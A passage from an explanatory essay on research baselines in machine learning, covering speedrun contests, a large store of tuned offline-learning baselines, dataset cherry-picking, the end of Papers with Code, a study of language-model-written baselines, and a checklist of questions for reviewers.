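A contest in which everyone starts from the best existing program removes the main reason for neglecting a baseline, because contestants gain by improving any part of that program. The Netflix Prize had a similar effect on old recommendation methods. In a speed contest, a researcher who compared a three-minute program with the original could report a 15-fold speed-up, but most of the credit would belong to earlier contestants. If the researcher cut the record from 3.0 to 2.9 minutes, their own contribution would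 be about 3%.

Speedruns are much cheaper than AlgoPerf because a run lasts minutes and the contestants do most of the work. They are also much narrower, with one dataset and one small model. The Muon optimizer came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and in tests by Wen and colleagues its advantage over a tuned AdamW shrank as models grew. A new method also has to fit into a program that other people have tuned around the old one, so it may lose even if it would win once the rest were retuned. A speedrun record is therefore good evidence of an improvement in that program, but weaker evidence about the idea behind it.

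### Stores of tuned baselines

Researchers can also tune the existing methods once and publish the results for others to use. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that learn to control robots or play games from recordings. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded actions. Other methods use the recorded rewards to work out which actions led to good results.

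The team tuned ten methods on up to 114 datasets, usually trying about 200 settings for each pair of method and dataset. This produced 162,864 trained programs and took nearly a million hours of processor time. On the 49 datasets that allowed a comparison, the tuned versions did much better than the original programs with their published settings. In the new ranking, one reward-based method, IQL, overtook another, BCQ. Behaviour cloning, which had often ranked near the bottom before, came close to the middle on robot tasks after tuning. A version of it that copies only selected recordings came first on Atari games.

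On robot tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took more trials to stabilize. A team can find good settings for every method and still rank the methods in the wrong order. The choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of the pairs examined, so running more seeds cannot make up for a poor search.

Omi and colleagues published the trained models, their scores and settings, and the code, along with a website that accepts new results. An author can now look up the score of a tuned baseline instead of producing one. That score is comparable only if the author uses the same datasets, which are newer versions of the ones in many earlier papers. The stored baselines will also become weak if nobody adds better methods.

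Authors who use a shared store can still choose which datasets they report. Omi and colleagues drew random groups from their 57 robot-control datasets and checked how often a method other than the overall winner came first in a group.

| Datasets in the group | Groups with a different winner (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 23.8 |
| 15 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 15.5 |
| 25 | about 10 |

Researchers searched 8,000 groups of datasets and, for each of three methods, found a group of 10 or 12 datasets that put that method clearly in first place. Many published comparisons are about that size, so an author could tune the baselines perfectly and still arrange a win by choosing the datasets. Authors can avoid this suspicion by reporting results on every dataset in the repository or by registering their selection before they run the new method, as one SMOTE study did with its protocol.

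### The end of Papers with Code

Public leaderboards take less work to run, because their maintainers collect scores without rerunning anything. For several years the largest collection was Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and listed the best scores on thousands of benchmarks. Anyone could add or correct an entry. Meta took over the site in 2019 and closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, opened a page of popular recent papers as a successor, but a list of popular papers doesn't show which method scores highest on a given dataset.

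The closure of Papers with Code removed the quickest way to find the strongest published method in many fields, and it showed the risk of relying on one company to maintain a shared record. Leaderboards that language models compile from published papers, like the one for graph learning, may take less work to keep up to date. But like Papers with Code, they repeat mistakes in those papers and can't show when everyone has tuned a baseline badly, as happened for years on MovieLens 10M.

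### Baselines written by a language model

In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply the simple baseline that authors leave out. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers that had introduced deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals since January 2024. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the training data and asked it to write a reasonable baseline. Its program could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without internet access or pretrained networks. The model had no access to the test answers.

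The team scored each baseline by its simple baseline strength, using the formula already applied to the invented leaf photographs, where 0 is no better than a trivial predictor and 1 matches the published method. If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the baseline 0.88 and the published method 0.90, then

$$\text{simple baseline strength} = \frac{0.88 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.95$$

The researchers made five attempts at each task and took the median. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

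The baselines did badly on a minority of tasks, with a strength below 0.5 on six. All six involved raw data, such as genetic sequences or atomic positions, that a program has to turn into useful features. Deep learning should have its clearest advantage on such data. But the baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of data, so the type of data doesn't fully explain the failures.

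The researchers varied what the model could see on a separate set of nine tasks. The median strength was 0.88 with the full text of the paper. Removing the text lowered it only to between 0.82 and 0.83, so the model did not depend on copying ideas from the paper. The median was 0.62 with a tenth of the training data and 0.17 with none. Letting the model revise its program for five hours raised the mean from 0.88 to 0.96, but this could be chance with so few tasks.

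The study probably overstates how well simple baselines perform. The model's instructions included the published score for most tasks, which gave it a target, and its training data may have included some of the papers or datasets. The baselines are also more fairly described as "quick to build" than "simple", since 47 of the 157 usable programs used PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, and 85 used large collections of decision trees.

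The sample also limits the conclusions because it includes only papers whose authors had shared their data, and those authors may be more careful than most. The researchers compared their baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep learning methods, so differences in the data split could have favored either the baselines or the deep learning methods. The strength also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In the worked example, a better trivial predictor that scored 0.80 would lower the strength from 0.95 to 0.80, even with the other two methods' scores unchanged.

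A strength of 95% does not show that the original paper used a weak baseline, since it may have reported an equally good one. The remaining 5% can still matter a great deal, in medicine for example. The 12 tasks where the baseline matched or beat the new method are more troubling. If those results hold up, the accuracy reported in those papers gives readers no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

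An automatic baseline is cheap enough for almost any author to run before submitting a paper. Reviewers may not be allowed to do the same. NeurIPS, for example, forbids them to share a submission or its code with a language model that the conference has not approved. Conferences would then have to run the baseline themselves or ask authors to include it. But authors could privately rerun it until they got a weak baseline, so they should publish every attempt.

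### Objections to strict demands

Strict demands from reviewers about baselines could stop work on a new idea before anyone has had time to improve it. A new approach may well lose to a method that hundreds of people have refined for ten years. NeurIPS tells area chairs that new approaches "can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results". For 2026, it also has a category for very original ideas that are too large to test fully in one paper, although authors must still support their claims strongly.

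Requiring strong baselines doesn't have to shut out new methods that lose to them. Authors can report the loss and explain why the idea is still worth pursuing. Strict comparisons have also helped unfashionable ideas. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* notes that neural networks became popular for image recognition only after they did well in prominent contests, because years of papers by their supporters had not convinced the field. New ideas will still be shut out, however, if reviewers continue to reject papers that report a loss. A conference that requires strong baselines therefore also has to enforce its rule against rejecting papers for not setting a record.

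A second worry is that rich laboratories will benefit most, because tuning takes so much computing. By JumpStart's figures, trying 25 settings for each of ten methods on 57 datasets takes 14,250 training runs, or roughly 85,000 hours of processor time at the project's average of about six hours per run. With the stored baselines, an author needs to tune only the new method, but that still takes about 8,500 hours, which is too much for many university groups.

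Reviewers can reduce the burden further by asking only for the experiments that a paper's claim requires. NeurIPS reminds them that authors may not have the computing power for large experiments at short notice. A small group could limit its claim to an improvement at a modest tuning budget on a few named datasets, and test that. Relaxing the standard for poorer groups would be a mistake, because a weak baseline misleads readers regardless of who ran it.

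The hardest objection to answer is that shared benchmarks can hold back a field's progress. If every paper must beat the same baseline on the same tasks, researchers will work on whatever suits those tasks. Omi and colleagues found that rankings of methods hardly carried over between recordings made by people, by hand-written programs and by other learned programs. A field that settled on one of these sources could spend years improving methods that do poorly on the others.

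Organisers can change the tasks from time to time. Kasimbeg and colleagues, for example, suggest adding language or diffusion models to AlgoPerf. Each change makes old scores useless for comparison, so someone has to pay to run the baselines again. For papers about a specific practical problem, NeurIPS instead asks reviewers to welcome unusual datasets if they suit the problem, and to expect comparisons with common methods from outside machine learning as well as with learned ones. This keeps the field more varied, but it also lets authors choose a benchmark that suits their method.

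### Questions for reviewers

A reviewer can answer these questions from the paper alone. If the paper gives no answer, the reviewer can ask the authors.

- What exactly do the authors claim, and which row of the results table tests it?
- How much of the new method's lead over a trivial predictor does the best simple baseline recover? If the table has no trivial predictor, the reviewer can often work out its score from the description of the data.
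- Is a method that the authors describe as leading missing from the table, and would including it change the conclusion?
- Who ran each baseline, and did the authors use its inventors' code?
- How many settings did the authors try for each method, and over what ranges?
- Did every method get the same data, time and number of attempts?
- Did the authors choose the settings without looking at the test scores?
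- Is the smallest margin larger than the error to expect from the number of test examples and random seeds?
- If the authors used only part of a standard set of datasets, why did they choose that part?
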